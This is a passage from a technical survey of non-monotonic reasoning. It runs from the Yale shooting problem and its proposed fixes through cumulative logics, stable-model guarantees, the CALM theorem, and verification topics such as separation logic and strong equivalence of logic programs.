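Lifschitz had found a similar example about moving blocks, which McCarthy (1986), in *Logic in AI*, describes. A robot tries to put block A on block B and then block B on block C. If the first action succeeds, the second fails, because a block with something on top of it can't move. Write a1 and a2 for the success of the two actions, and ab1 and ab2 for something being abnormal about them:

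- ¬ab1 → a1
- a1 → ¬a2
- ¬ab2 → a2

There are two minimal models. In one, the first action succeeds and blocks the second, as expected. In the other, the first fails for no reason and the second succeeds. McCarthy noticed that "a1 → ¬a2" is logically equivalent to "not a1 or not a2", so exchanging the two actions leaves the theory unchanged. A method that depends only on which models make the axioms true therefore can't rank the first action above the second. Doing so requires more information, such as the order of events, the causes, or the direction in which the designer wrote the rule.

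### Bad logic or bad axioms?

Hanks and McDermott concluded that the problem went beyond one story. They argued that a designer has to know which models are the right ones and then find an axiom that selects them, so the choice of models justifies the axiom. This contradicted the hope that circumscription, with one simple addition to classical logic, would minimise the right things in any subject. They also claimed that the consequences of circumscribing a large theory can be very hard to characterise and "may not be at all what we intended". Their own example was a small theory whose consequences two people could work out by hand, so it is better evidence that consequences can be unintended than that they are hard to characterise.

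In a longer 1987 version, which Mott quotes, they added that the only way anyone had used circumscribed theories was to start with the desired conclusion, build an instance of the circumscription axiom from it, and check whether the conclusion followed. The example with a and b works this way, because whoever chooses "is a or is b" as p already suspects that only a and b have the property.

McCarthy had read their technical report before the conference paper appeared. In *Notes on "Temporal Reasoning and Default Logics"*, dated 17 January 1986, he called the example important but was surprised by "the generality of your pessimistic conclusions" given how little evidence there was. He thought all three logics might handle the story with revised axioms, such as ones that treat causes as objects. In his view, to show that logic couldn't do it, somebody would have to find a general property of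 the reasoning that all logical systems lack. He thought this had happened once before, when researchers noticed that common sense is non-monotonic and that every existing logic was monotonic.

McCarthy also rejected the idea that a theory needs a single minimal model. He thought circumscription was right to leave open whether Nixon was a pacifist. It can still answer other questions about him. If Republicans are normally conservative and Quakers normally affirm instead of swearing oaths, it concludes that Nixon was a conservative who affirmed. McCarthy admitted that this didn't solve the shooting problem, because people agree that Nixon's pacifism is an open question, but everyone who reads the story about Fred assumes the gun stayed loaded.

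McDermott went on to question the whole programme of writing down common-sense knowledge in logic. In *A critique of pure reason* (1987), he traces the programme to Patrick Hayes, who in 1978 had called for an all-out effort to formalise what people know about the everyday physical world. McCarthy called the essay a recantation, since McDermott had been a prominent advocate of logic in AI. In *Notes on McDermott's Critique of Pure Reason* (October 1986), McCarthy claimed that his group had already produced two formalisms that solve the problem of Fred's death, though he granted that McDermott might yet find a problem that takes years to solve.

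In *Logic, Rationality, and Rational Psychology*, Doyle (1987) largely agreed with McDermott that most reasoning isn't deduction but thought he was too pessimistic. Doyle saw a default as a preference for making a particular assumption. On this view, a designer can still specify a program's reasoning before writing it, but must specify its preferences as well as its beliefs. The four axioms don't include a preference for an uneventful wait over a harmless shot.

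### Preferring late surprises

Yoav Shoham's repair selects the chronologically minimal models, in which abnormalities happen as late as possible. The wait comes before the shot, so this rules out the model with an abnormal wait and leaves the one in which Fred dies. Shoham built a logic on this criterion and proved that every theory in a restricted class has exactly one chronologically minimal model.

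Chronological minimisation assumes that explanations run from earlier to later, but Henry Kautz described a case in which they don't. Suppose someone leaves a car in a car park for two nights and finds it gone on the second morning. It could have disappeared on either night. Ordinary circumscription has a minimal model for each possibility, so it correctly leaves the question open. Chronological minimisation gives the missing conclusion about Fred, but here it keeps the car in place for as long as possible and so implies that the car disappeared on the second night, although nothing in the story supports this.

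Hanks and McDermott noted another limit of chronological minimisation. It keeps the gun loaded forever, even though it's reasonable to assume that the gun is no longer loaded if several years pass between loading and shooting.

Lifschitz's pointwise circumscription is more flexible. It minimises abnormality one point at a time, in an order that the designer specifies with a formula. Each point is a combination of a fact, an event and a situation. Putting earlier points first solves the shooting problem but brings back the problem with the car. The designer could choose another order for the car, but would first have to know the right answer. McCarthy accepted time-based priorities only as a stopgap, since people sometimes reason from the present back to the past. He wanted a standard policy that would apply to any collection of facts, so that the conclusions would depend only on the facts.

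In 1987, Lifschitz tried minimising causes instead. In his theory, facts change only when an event causes them to. The axioms give waiting no effects, so the gun stays loaded without any ranking by time. In a draft article, *Mathematical Logic in Artificial Intelligence* (1987), McCarthy wrote that this method works well on the shooting problem but would probably need further changes.

Schubert's *Monotonic Solution of the Frame Problem in the Situation Calculus* (1990) gives an example in which minimising causes leads to an unjustified conclusion. A robot drops an object, which under the axioms breaks if it is fragile, but nobody knows whether it is. McCarthy's abnormality method and Lifschitz's causal method both assume as little change as possible, so they imply that the object doesn't break and therefore wasn't fragile. A robot using either method could reach this conclusion just by planning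 to drop the object.

### Rules that work in one direction

Mott rewrote the shooting story as a Prolog program and reported that Prolog gets the right answer. He could not say which extra process made it do so. The earlier account of stable models supplies an explanation. The essential part of such a program is:

- loaded after loading
- loaded after waiting if loaded after loading and not emptied by waiting
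- dead after shooting if loaded after waiting

No rule has "emptied by waiting" as its head, so the program can't derive it and concludes that the gun stays loaded and Fred dies. The program is stratified and has one stable model. It can't make the backward argument, which uses axiom 3 in reverse, from "the shot was normal" to "the gun wasn't loaded", because a logic program applies a rule only from its body to its head.

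In 1987, Paul Morris similarly found that the unintended outcome disappears when a truth maintenance system represents the story, because the system's justifications also work in only one direction. The outcome can also disappear in default logic if the designer replaces axiom 4 with a default whose justification differs from its consequent: if f is true and it's consistent to assume that the event doesn't end f, conclude that f is still true. A reasoner using this default never records "the shot was normal" as a belief, so it has no premise from which to deduce that the gun was empty.

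One-way rules fail when the information is about the end of the story. Suppose a witness reports that Fred was unharmed after the shot. Most people would conclude that the gun wasn't loaded, and the original axioms imply this too if the report means that Fred isn't dead. The program still derives "dead after shooting". If the designer adds a constraint that rules this out, the program has no stable model and never concludes that something emptied the gun.

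### Situations that exist in advance

Andrew Baker showed in 1991 that circumscription can solve the problem without a preference for earlier or later events. His method lets the outcome of each event vary while minimising abnormality. It also adds an axiom that a situation exists for every possible combination of facts, whether or not it occurs in the story.

One of these situations has a living Fred and a loaded gun, and by axiom 3 a shot in that situation is abnormal in every model. In the original theory, unloading the gun during the wait meant that the shot in the story was not abnormal, so the wait's abnormality replaced the shot's. With Baker's axiom, the abnormality in that first situation remains whatever happens in the story, so an abnormal wait only adds another and the second model is no longer minimal.

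Baker's method still favors models with as little change as the axioms permit, which gives wrong conclusions when an action has an uncertain outcome. Suppose the only axiom about tossing a coin is that it shows heads or tails afterward. If the coin showed heads before the toss, it shows heads again in the model with the least change, so the theory implies that a toss never changes which side the coin shows.

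### Back to monotonic logic

Schubert's solution uses no defaults. Following a suggestion by Andrew Haas, he wrote what he called explanation-closure axioms, which list every action that could produce a given kind of change. In one of his examples, a robot that stops holding an object must have put it down or dropped it. Walking is neither, so ordinary deduction shows that the robot still holds the object after walking across the room. For the object that might be fragile, the axiom is that if it breaks, the robot must have dropped it. This leaves open whether dropping it will break it. If we find it broken after a single unknown action, we can deduce from the axiom that the action was a drop, but we can't identify the action using circumscription without the axiom.

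Reiter's successor-state axioms, from 1991, combine the effects of actions and the explanations for change into one statement per fact. A fact is true after an action if and only if the action made it true, or it was true already and the action didn't make it false. If loading, waiting and shooting are different events and nothing in the story empties the gun, the axioms for the shooting story are:

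T(LOADED, RESULT(a, s)) ↔ a = LOAD ∨ T(LOADED, s)

T(ALIVE, RESULT(a, s)) ↔ T(ALIVE, s) ∧ ¬(a = SHOOT ∧ T(LOADED, s))

The first axiom implies that the gun is loaded after loading and still loaded after waiting. The second implies that Fred is alive until the shot and dead afterwards. The biconditional for "loaded" rules out the gun becoming unloaded on its own, so there is no unintended model to eliminate.

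The designer has to know every way a fact can change. Schubert knew that this is hard to guarantee outside small, predictable worlds. Other agents may be present, and even a good list of explanations sometimes fails. If the designer later adds a thief who removes the bullets, the axiom for "loaded" implies that the gun is still loaded after the theft. Adding an axiom that the theft unloads the gun would make the theory contradictory, so the designer has to replace the old axiom, as with Clark's completion.

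### How much one example can show

We can't infer from the shooting problem how often experts misjudge their theories. Nobody counted the theories from those years that behaved as their designers intended, and researchers had little reason to publish them. Hanks and McDermott's *Nonmonotonic logic and temporal projection* (1987) is the journal version of a conference paper that won a prize, and a paper about a theory that behaved as expected would probably not have won one. Critics who were looking for weaknesses came up with the examples of the stolen car and the fragile object. None of these examples involves a program that anyone relied on.

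The mistake is informative partly because the theory is so small that nobody can blame thousands of rules or a shortage of computing power. McCarthy had chosen the method for problems of this kind, and Hanks and McDermott counted themselves among those who had engaged in "wishful thinking" about non-monotonic logic. None of them had done the calculation. Once Hanks and McDermott wrote out the two models, anyone could check them against four axioms. McCarthy objected to the lesson they drew from the models, not to the models themselves.

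## What still holds after axioms are added?

In a non-monotonic system, a new axiom can remove an old conclusion, but some axioms cannot remove certain conclusions. For example, adding "reviewed" to the original door program never removes a permit. An engineer who knows which additions are harmless can extend a program without rechecking all its earlier conclusions.

### Three weaker principles

Kraus, Lehmann and Magidor (1990), in *Nonmonotonic Reasoning, Preferential Models and Cumulative Logics*, complained that researchers had nearly always described non-monotonic reasoning by the property it lacks, monotonicity. They looked instead for properties it has or should have. They wrote A |∼ B for "if A, normally B", where A is everything the reasoner knows about the situation. Monotonicity would mean that if A |∼ C, then A ∧ B |∼ C for any B.

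The first of their weaker principles is cut:

if A |∼ B and A ∧ B |∼ C, then A |∼ C.

Under the rule called cut, anything that follows from the facts together with an earlier conclusion also follows from the facts alone. For example, if some friends expect rain tonight, and expect the horse Fireball to win tomorrow's race if it rains, they should expect Fireball to win. Cut lets an engineer rely on intermediate results, because storing them can't produce conclusions that didn't already follow from the facts.

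Cautious monotony is the reverse guarantee, that storing a conclusion can't remove any:

if A |∼ B and A |∼ C, then A ∧ B |∼ C.

If the friends expect rain and also expect Fireball to win, they should still expect Fireball to win once it has rained. The two principles imply that if A |∼ B, then A and A ∧ B have the same consequences. Kraus and colleagues call such reasoning cumulative. A cumulative program can save and reuse its results without changing its other answers.

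Both principles treat a conclusion as if it were as certain as the facts behind it, which fails if "normally" means "with a probability above 80%". Suppose it rains on 90 nights out of 100, and Fireball wins after 75 of the rainy nights and none of the dry ones. Rain (90%) and a win given rain (83%) both pass the threshold, but the overall probability of a win is only 75%, so cut fails. Now suppose it rains on 82 of the 100 nights and Fireball wins 82 races, and all 18 losses follow rain. Rain and a win each pass the threshold at 82%, but Fireball wins after only 64 of the 82 rainy nights (78%), so cautious monotony fails.

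Rational monotony covers facts that the reasoner hadn't already concluded:

if A |∼ C, and A |∼ ¬B does not hold, then A ∧ B |∼ C.

*What does a conditional knowledge base entail?* (Lehmann and Magidor, 1992) argues that every reasonable method of non-monotonic inference should keep its conclusions when given a new fact, unless it had already concluded that the fact was false. Suppose the hosts of a party expect it to be great and have no expectation that Peter will stay away. If they learn that he is coming, they should still expect a great party. If they thought he might spoil it, they would have expected a great party only if they also expected him to stay away. When a system satisfies this principle, an engineer can rely on its conclusions until it is given a fact that contradicts one of them.

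Lehmann and Magidor also prove that reasoning satisfies rational monotony and their other basic rules exactly when it comes from a ranking of possible situations. More normal situations have lower ranks, and A |∼ C holds when C is true in all the lowest-ranked situations where A is true. If B is true in at least one of those situations, then the lowest-ranked situations where A and B are both true are among them, so C is true there too. If B is false in all of them, the reasoner has to consider less normal situations, where C may be false.

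Circumscription doesn't always satisfy rational monotony. Kraus and colleagues give an example in which a reasoner assumes that as few things as possible are special, while leaving open which things are beautiful. With no other information, he concludes that an object isn't special. If he then learns that it is beautiful if and only if it is special, he loses this conclusion, because it could be both. If he instead learns that it is beautiful or special but not both, he also loses the conclusion, because it could be special and not beautiful. One of these two statements must be true, so he can foresee losing the conclusion whichever one he learns.

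Even where rational monotony holds, it guarantees little for a closed-world program with one stable model. For an employee without a flag, the door program concludes "not flagged", "not reviewed", and the negation of every other atom it can't derive. Every new fact therefore contradicts one of the program's earlier conclusions, and in that case rational monotony doesn't guarantee that "permit" still follows.

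These principles are about new facts, but people also add rules. Lehmann and Magidor represent a rule with exceptions as a statement A |∼ B and ask which other statements follow from a set of them. With the basic inference rules but without rational monotony, adding a statement to the set never removes a consequence, but few conclusions follow. We can't infer "employees with red cars normally get a permit" from "employees normally get a permit", because employees with red cars might be an exception. Lehmann and Magidor's method, rational closure, allows this inference by assuming that having a red car is irrelevant. Adding the rule that employees with red cars normally don't get a permit removes the conclusion. Rational closure is still cumulative, so adding a rule that it already entails changes nothing.

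### When storing a result changes the others

Kraus and colleagues report that David Makinson showed default logic to satisfy cut but not always cautious monotony. His counterexample has no facts and two defaults. Let p be "Ann is on duty" and q be "Bob is on duty":

- : p / p
- p ∨ q : ¬p / ¬p

The default without a prerequisite is that Ann is on duty unless there is evidence that she isn't. The other default is that if Ann or Bob is on duty, it normally isn't Ann.

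If the guess contains p, the default for p applies. "p or q" follows from p, so the default for "not p" has its prerequisite, but it doesn't apply because its justification conflicts with p. The result is p and its consequences, which matches the guess. If the guess contains "not p", the default for p doesn't apply, so "p or q" can't be derived. The default for "not p" then lacks its prerequisite, and the guess fails because "not p" can't be derived either. A guess with neither p nor "not p" fails because the default for p would add p. The theory therefore has one extension, which contains both p and "p or q".

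If the program now stores "p or q" as a fact, the old extension remains, but a guess containing "not p" and q also succeeds. "Not p" blocks the default for p, and the stored fact supplies the prerequisite of the other default, which yields "not p". Together, "p or q" and "not p" imply q. A sceptical reasoner therefore no longer concludes that Ann is on duty, even though it had already accepted the only new axiom.

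Originally, "p or q" depended on p, so it couldn't be part of an argument against p. Storing it as a fact discards that dependence. A truth maintenance system keeps the dependence if it records p as the justification for "p or q", because "p or q" then becomes OUT whenever p does.

The same thing can happen with stable models. Take the program:

- a if not b
- b if not a
- p if not p
- p if not a

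The rules for a and b allow either one. "p if not p" eliminates any model in which p has no other support, and the only other support for p is the absence of a. The table shows what happens to three guesses before and after someone adds p as a fact:

| Guess | Atoms derived from the original program | Atoms derived after adding p |
|---|---|---|
| a | a, p | a, p |
| a, p | a | a, p |
| b, p | b, p | b, p |

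The only stable model of the original program is {b, p}, so b and p are both sceptical consequences. Adding p as a fact makes {a, p} stable as well, because p no longer depends on the absence of a. As a result, p is still a sceptical consequence, but b is not. Brewka and Dix use a nearly identical program to show that stable models lack relevance.

The well-founded semantics doesn't lose b here, because b was never among its conclusions. Its overestimate contains a, b and p, and using this as the guess deletes every rule, so all three atoms are undefined. Adding p makes p true and leaves a and b undefined.

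Turner cites John Schlipf's result that adding an atom to a program as a fact leaves the stable models unchanged if the atom is true in the program's well-founded model. An engineer can therefore safely store such atoms even when the program's answers come from stable models. Answer set solvers make considerable use of this result.

Stable models always satisfy cut. If p belongs to a stable model, that model is still stable after someone adds p, so storing a sceptical consequence can add models but never remove one. Turner proves that it can't add any either if the program is finite and has no odd cycle in its dependency graph. In the example, "p if not p" is an odd cycle. Jürgen Dix found a program in which the cycle is harder to see:

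- a if not b
- b if c and not a
- c if a

Its only stable model is {a, c}. If someone stores c as a fact, {b, c} becomes stable too, and a is no longer a sceptical consequence. The odd cycle runs from a to c to b and back to a, with one negative arrow. As in Makinson's theory, the stored result, c, originally depended on the conclusion it now helps to undermine, a.

Kraus and colleagues hold that a system must satisfy at least cut and cautious monotony to count as a logic. By that standard, neither default logic nor sceptical reasoning with stable models qualifies. But they admit that they may have set this minimum only because they knew nothing interesting about weaker systems.

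### Restricting what people can add

Cautious monotony covers only adding statements that the system has already concluded, and most new facts aren't like that. Lifschitz (1993), in *Restricted Monotonicity*, considers problems in which designers know in advance what kinds of assumption people may add. Each assumption narrows the range of situations that the theory describes, so any conclusion that was true in all of them should remain so. A good solution should therefore be monotonic with respect to these assumptions, even if it is non-monotonic in other ways.

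To express this formally, choose a set of statements that people may add, called parameters, and a set of conclusions that matter, called outputs. Let Q and R be sets of parameters. A theory T has restricted monotonicity if

whenever Q ⊆ R, every output that follows from T ∪ Q also follows from T ∪ R.

For example, suppose a theory describes someone who waits, then aims a gun at Fred and pulls the trigger, but doesn't specify whether the gun is loaded. The parameters are "the gun is loaded at the start" and "the gun is not loaded at the start", and the outputs are statements about whether Fred survives. If the theory leaves his survival open until someone adds a parameter, it has restricted monotonicity. If it treats "not loaded" as true because "loaded" isn't among the facts, it implies that Fred survives, and adding that the gun is loaded removes this conclusion.

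The theory with restricted monotonicity can still use a non-monotonic rule to conclude that a loaded gun stays loaded during the wait. If an axiom were added saying that waiting empties the gun, the conclusion that Fred dies would no longer follow. This doesn't violate restricted monotonicity, because the axiom isn't one of the parameters. Lifschitz argues that designers should identify a problem's parameters and check that their solutions have this property.

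For logic programs, an engineer can sometimes establish restricted monotonicity from the form of the rules. Kenneth Kunen called a program signed if we can divide its atoms into two groups in the following way. Each rule's head is in the same group as its conditions without "not" and in the other group from its conditions with "not". The original door program is signed:

| One group | The other group |
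|---|---|
| employee, permit, reviewed, cleared | flagged, suspended |

*A Monotonicity Theorem for Extended Logic Programs* (Turner, 1993) compares the conclusions of programs that share such a division. For programs like the door program, its theorem implies that adding rules with heads in one group never removes a sceptical consequence in that group, as long as the enlarged program is still signed with the same groups. This is because atoms support others in their own group and undermine those in the other.

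If an employee has a permit, adding the fact "reviewed" or the rule "permit if visitor and not suspended" can't remove it. Adding the fact "flagged" can remove the permit, but not "suspended". The program has restricted monotonicity if the parameters are "employee" and "reviewed" and the outputs are "permit" and "cleared".

Counting negations along paths gave similar guarantees for programs without cycles. Turner's theorem also applies to programs with cycles, such as the door program with the extra rule "cleared if not suspended". This rule fits the division, so a review can't remove a permit that is a sceptical consequence, even though the program may have two stable models. The rule "flagged if permit" doesn't fit, because it connects the two groups without a "not".

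A program may also no longer be signed after a harmless-looking addition. With the rules "write a log entry if permit" and "write a log entry if suspended", the log entry would have to be in both groups. These rules don't create an odd cycle, so storing sceptical consequences is still safe, but Turner's theorem no longer covers the whole program. Maher's *On Signings and the Well-Founded Semantics* proves versions of this and related theorems in which a lower part of the program, called the floor, doesn't have to be signed.

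Sceptical consequences are also easier to compute for signed programs. Phan Minh Dung proved in 1992 that a signed program's sceptical consequences are exactly the atoms that the well-founded semantics makes true. Brewka and Dix report that, for programs without variables, computing the well-founded semantics takes quadratic time, while deciding sceptical consequences under stable models is co-NP-complete in general.

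### Protecting the lower part of a program

If several departments add rules to the same program, the security team can use a splitting set to ensure that nobody else's rules affect who gets a permit. A set of atoms U is a splitting set if every rule whose head is in U uses only atoms in U. The rules that use only atoms in U are the bottom of the program, and the other rules are the top.

In 1994, Lifschitz and Turner proved that solving such a program in layers, the bottom first and then the top, gives exactly the stable models of the whole program.

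If all new rules have heads outside U, the bottom doesn't change, and every stable model of the enlarged program agrees with one of the bottom's stable models on the atoms in U. An atom in U that has the same truth value in all of the bottom's stable models therefore keeps that value in every stable model of the enlarged program. So the security team can also rely on the conclusion that someone does *not* have a permit, which even a monotonic system can lose when people are free to add rules.

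Let U be the set of six atoms in the original door program. The facilities department can add the rules "unlock the lift if permit" and "call a guard if suspended" without affecting anyone's permit. That guarantee doesn't cover adding the fact "flagged" or the rule "flagged if permit", because the head of both, "flagged", is in U.

The top can still eliminate models, as the rule "logged if permit and not logged" did, so the team also has to check that the enlarged program has a stable model. The enlarged program always has one if the bottom does and the new rules are stratified.

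The theorem also explains how storing p could remove b in the earlier example. The set {a, b} is a splitting set for that program, and the bottom of the program has two stable models, {a} and {b}, so b isn't a sceptical consequence of the bottom alone. It followed from the whole program only because the rules for p eliminated {a}, and they stopped doing so once p was a fact.

### Answering before all the data have arrived

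In a distributed system, each computer's theory grows as messages arrive from the others. Suppose an office keeps its records on several servers, and the rule for opening the door is "permit if employee and trained". A server that has received both facts about Ann can let her in immediately, since nothing that arrives later can invalidate the conclusion. If the rule is "permit if employee and not suspended", the server must first confirm that no other server has a record of her suspension. Waiting for this confirmation is a form of coordination, and it slows distributed systems.

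In a 2010 keynote, the database researcher Joseph Hellerstein conjectured a connection between "consistency and logical monotonicity", or CALM for short. Roughly, the claim is that a distributed program can give consistent answers without coordination if and only if what it computes is monotonic.

Hellerstein and Alvaro (2019), in *Keeping CALM*, contrast deadlock detection with garbage collection. A deadlock occurs when processes wait for one another in a circle. A computer that finds such a circle in incomplete data can report it immediately, because learning about more dependencies doesn't break the circle. Garbage collection frees memory that no part of a program refers to. A computer can't safely free an object just because it hasn't found a reference to it, since there may be one on another computer.

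Ameloot, Neven and Van den Bussche (2010), in *Relational transducers for declarative networking*, turned the conjecture into a theorem. In their model, every computer in a network runs the same program, called a relational transducer, which queries its local data, sends messages and produces output. The result depends on several conditions:

- The input facts may be distributed among the computers in any way, including with copies.
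- Messages may take any length of time and arrive in any order, but they all arrive eventually.
- A computer can't withdraw an output.
- The network is consistent if the same input always leads to the same total output, whatever the network, the distribution of facts and the order of messages.
- The network is coordination-free if, for every input, there is some distribution of the facts for which the computers produce the whole output without reading any messages.

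The last condition distinguishes coordination from ordinary data exchange. If every server already has every fact, a program for "permit if employee and trained" can answer without reading any messages. A program that needs confirmation from the other servers must still wait, because a server that has all the facts cannot verify that it has them all.

Ameloot and colleagues prove that coordination-free networks can compute only monotonic queries. For a network of at least two computers, suppose that the correct output for an input I includes "permit", and let J be an input that contains all the facts in I and more. For some distribution of I, one computer outputs "permit" without reading any messages. If J is distributed so that this computer has the same facts as before and another computer has the rest, and all messages are delayed, the first computer outputs "permit" again. It can't withdraw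 this output, and consistency requires every run on J to give the same total output, so "permit" must be part of the correct output for J.

For the converse, suppose every computer sends all its facts to the others and evaluates the query on the facts it has so far. If the query is monotonic, each early answer is also correct for the complete data, so a computer can output it without waiting. Eventually every computer has all the facts, so the combined output is complete.

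The theorem is about what a program computes, and a program that contains "not" can still compute something monotonic. For example, the rules "permit if employee and not suspended" and "permit if employee and suspended" together give every employee a permit. Banning "not" therefore guarantees monotonicity but also rejects some monotonic programs.

The theorem also assumes that the computers have no advance information about how the facts are distributed. If the designer guarantees that one computer holds every flag, that computer can conclude "not flagged" from its own data without querying the others.

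An engineer can combine such a guarantee with Turner's theorem. Suppose each door's server has complete staff and flag records, and only reviews arrive late. Under the original door rules, a late review can't remove a permit, so the server can open the door immediately for anyone who has one. But it can't treat a refusal as final, because a review that would clear the person may still arrive.

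## What does this mean for verifying programs?

A server can open the door before late reviews arrive only because somebody proved a theorem about the door rules. In program verification, an engineer proves that a program meets its specification, a precise statement of what it should do. The proof covers every permitted input, not just the ones somebody tested. Programs usually keep growing after the proof is finished, and which later changes leave it valid depends on whether the program's own rules contain "not".

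### Proofs about ordinary programs

Tony Hoare introduced the standard notation in 1969. The Hoare triple {P} C {Q} means that if P is true before the command C runs, and C finishes, then Q is true afterwards. P is the precondition and Q the postcondition. Suppose an office has a fire limit, and the door's program counts people as they come in:

{people < limit} people := people + 1 {people ≤ limit}

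The command increases "people" by one. Hoare's rule for such commands works backwards from the postcondition, replacing "people" with "people + 1" to give people + 1 ≤ limit. The triple holds if the precondition implies this. It does here, because for whole numbers x < y implies x + 1 ≤ y.

An engineer would normally take that last fact from a library of proved theorems. Provers use monotonic logic mainly so that engineers can reuse a lemma in many proofs and colleagues can extend the library without rechecking those proofs.

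Monotonicity guarantees only that a proof stays valid when statements are added to the theory. If a programmer changes the command so that it adds two, the old triple is still true of the old command, but the office no longer runs that command.

A new axiom can also make the theory inconsistent. Suppose someone adds the axiom that (x / y) × y = x for all numbers x and y, forgetting that y can be 0. Then (1 / 0) × 0 = 1. But anything times 0 is 0, so 1 = 0. Since everything follows from a contradiction, a prover can "verify" any program. Users of Lean, a program that checks formal proofs, therefore mostly add definitions and proved theorems, which can't introduce a contradiction if the underlying logic has none.

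### "And nothing else changes"

A postcondition describes what a procedure achieves but doesn't constrain what else it changes. If the procedure suspend(x) has the postcondition "x is suspended", then a procedure that suspends the whole staff meets the specification, and so does one that suspends x and deletes every flag. *On the frame problem in procedure specifications* (Borgida, Mylopoulos and Reiter, 1995) identifies this as the frame problem. The specification also needs to state that nothing else changes, but stating this for every piece of data makes the specification long and hard to revise.

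Their solution adapts the explanation-closure axioms that Schubert used for robots. For each kind of data, the engineer lists the procedures that can change it, and as with the robot, the list has to be complete. For example, if a person's suspension status has changed, the program must have run "suspend" or "reinstate" on that person. Ordinary deduction then shows that printing a badge doesn't change any suspensions.

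Twenty years later, in *Framing the frame problem (new paper)*, Meyer (2015) still called framing one of the most vexing open problems of verification, particularly for object-oriented programs. In such programs, two names can refer to the same object. If "deputy" and "manager" both refer to Ann's record, a command that suspends the deputy also suspends the manager without mentioning her. Meyer's method infers from a procedure's postcondition what the procedure may change, and separately computes from the code what it does change. The first step is non-monotonic. If a postcondition doesn't mention flags, we infer that flags stay the same, and adding a clause about flags removes this conclusion.

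Separation logic, which John Reynolds, Peter O'Hearn and others developed around 2000, handles shared objects without giving up monotonicity. It has a connective ∗, which means "and separately". P ∗ R is true if the memory divides into two parts with nothing in common, and P is true of one part and R of the other. The frame rule is

if {P} C {Q}, then {P ∗ R} C {Q ∗ R},

provided that C doesn't assign a value to any variable that R mentions.

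Let C be the command that suspends the deputy. Its proof is about one record, which is active before the command and suspended after it. If the manager has a separate active record, the frame rule implies that the manager's record is still active afterwards. The same holds for ten thousand other separate records, none of which the proof mentions. If the rule used the ordinary "and" instead of ∗, it would be wrong, because "manager" and "deputy" could both refer to Ann's record.

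The rule works because a triple in separation logic, unlike one of Hoare's, also guarantees that C uses no existing memory beyond the part that P describes. An engineer therefore can't prove the triple if C touches a record that P leaves out. After proving it, the engineer can use it inside any larger program in which the rest of the data is separate. The engineer can then deduce that other records stay the same, without relying on a default that new information could override.

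### When the program itself contains "not"

Monotonic logic can also prove theorems about a non-monotonic program. For example, it can prove that the three door rules and the fact "employee" have exactly one stable model, which contains "permit". This theorem will always be true, but it covers only the program with exactly those four statements. When a clerk adds "flagged", the program is a different one. After any addition, the engineer must recheck whether "permit" follows, unless one of the guarantees for signed programs or splitting sets applies.

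Comparing two programs' stable models can be just as misleading. Cabalar's *Alternative Characterizations for Strong Equivalence of Logic Programs* compares a program consisting of the fact "p" with one consisting of the rule "p if not q". Each has {p} as its only stable model. Adding the fact q to both changes the first program's stable model to {p, q} and the second's to {q}.

This is a practical problem for engineers who want to replace part of a program with a simpler or faster version. Heuer (2020), in *Automated Verification of Equivalence Properties in Advanced Logic Programs*, distinguishes three standards that a replacement might meet:

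- Two programs are equivalent if they have the same stable models.
- They are uniformly equivalent if they still have the same stable models whatever facts anyone adds to both.
- They are strongly equivalent if they still have the same stable models whatever rules anyone adds to both.

An example modelled on one of Heuer's shows that the third standard is stricter than the second. Suppose a program contains the rules "permit if employee and suspended" and "permit if employee and not suspended". An engineer notices that every employee gets a permit either way and replaces both rules with "permit if employee". The two versions give the same results whatever facts are added. Later, the office decides that every new permit starts out suspended and adds the rule "suspended if permit". For an employee, the short version now has one stable model, with a permit and a suspension, while the original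 has none. If we guess that the person isn't suspended, the original rules yield a permit and then a suspension, which contradicts the guess. If we guess that the person is suspended, the remaining rules for "permit" and "suspended" each need the other's conclusion first, so they yield neither.

### Testing for every possible addition

Strong equivalence covers infinitely many possible additions to the two programs, so nobody can check it by trying them all. *Strongly equivalent logic programs* (Lifschitz, Pearce and Valverde, 2001) gives a test that considers only the programs themselves. They are strongly equivalent exactly when they are equivalent in the logic of here-and-there, which Arend Heyting described in 1930.

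A model in this logic is a pair of sets of atoms, H ("here") and T ("there"), where T contains everything in H. Heuer describes the atoms in H as provably true and those in T as possibly true. An atom counts as true if it is in H, whereas "not p" counts as true only if p isn't in T. A rule has to hold for the pair and for T by itself.

Turner's *Strong Equivalence Made Easy* restates the test using the reduct from the definition of stable models. A set of atoms satisfies a rule if it contains the rule's head whenever the rule's body is true in the set. The pair (H, T) is a model of a program if T satisfies the program and H satisfies the program's reduct relative to T. Two programs are strongly equivalent exactly when the same pairs are models of both.

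For Cabalar's two programs, the pairs are:

| T | H for the fact "p" | H for the rule "p if not q" |
|---|---|---|
| {} | none | none |
| {p} | {p} | {p} |
| {q} | none | {}, {q} |
| {p, q} | {p}, {p, q} | {}, {p}, {q}, {p, q} |

A set T is a stable model exactly when T itself is the only possible H in its row. Both programs have {p} as their only stable model, so they are equivalent. But they aren't strongly equivalent, because the last two rows differ between the programs.

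Adding the fact q removes every pair whose H lacks q. In the column for the fact "p", only {p, q} is left in the last row, so {p, q} becomes stable. In the other column, only {q} is left in the row for {q}, so {q} becomes stable, but {p, q} does not because the last row still contains the smaller set {q}.

Turner's proof uses the fact that when two sets of rules are combined, the result has exactly the pairs that both sets share. Adding a rule can therefore only remove pairs, just as adding an axiom in classical logic can only remove models, so here-and-there is a monotonic logic. The non-monotonicity comes from the final step, which chooses sets without rivals, because removing a rival can create a new stable model. De Jongh and Hendriks (2003) point out in *Characterization of Strongly Equivalent Logic Programs in Intermediate Logics* that working in a well-understood monotonic logic makes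 it simpler to verify that one part of a program can replace another.

The test can also show what a confusing rule does. *Logic programs with propositional connectives and aggregates* (2008) notes that "p if not p" is strongly equivalent to a constraint that rejects every model without p. By the same test, the earlier rule "logged if permit and not logged" is strongly equivalent to a constraint that rejects every model with a permit and no log entry.

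Strong equivalence is a more demanding property than equivalence, but it can be easier to check. A single pair that belongs to one program and not the other is enough to show that the two are not strongly equivalent, and a computer can check a proposed pair quickly. Turner shows that deciding strong equivalence is therefore in the class co-NP, even for programs whose rules can have "or" in the head. For those programs, deciding ordinary equivalence is at least as hard as any problem at the second level of the polynomial hierarchy. When two programs are not strongly equivalent, his proof also gives an addition, made up only of facts and rules with a single condition, that makes them behave differently.

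### How anthem verifies a program

If two programs are strongly equivalent, one can replace the other, but both may be wrong. *Verifying Tight Logic Programs with ANTHEM and VAMPIRE* (Fandinno, Lifschitz and colleagues, 2020) combines a translator, anthem, with Vampire, an automatic theorem prover for classical logic, to check a program against an independent specification.

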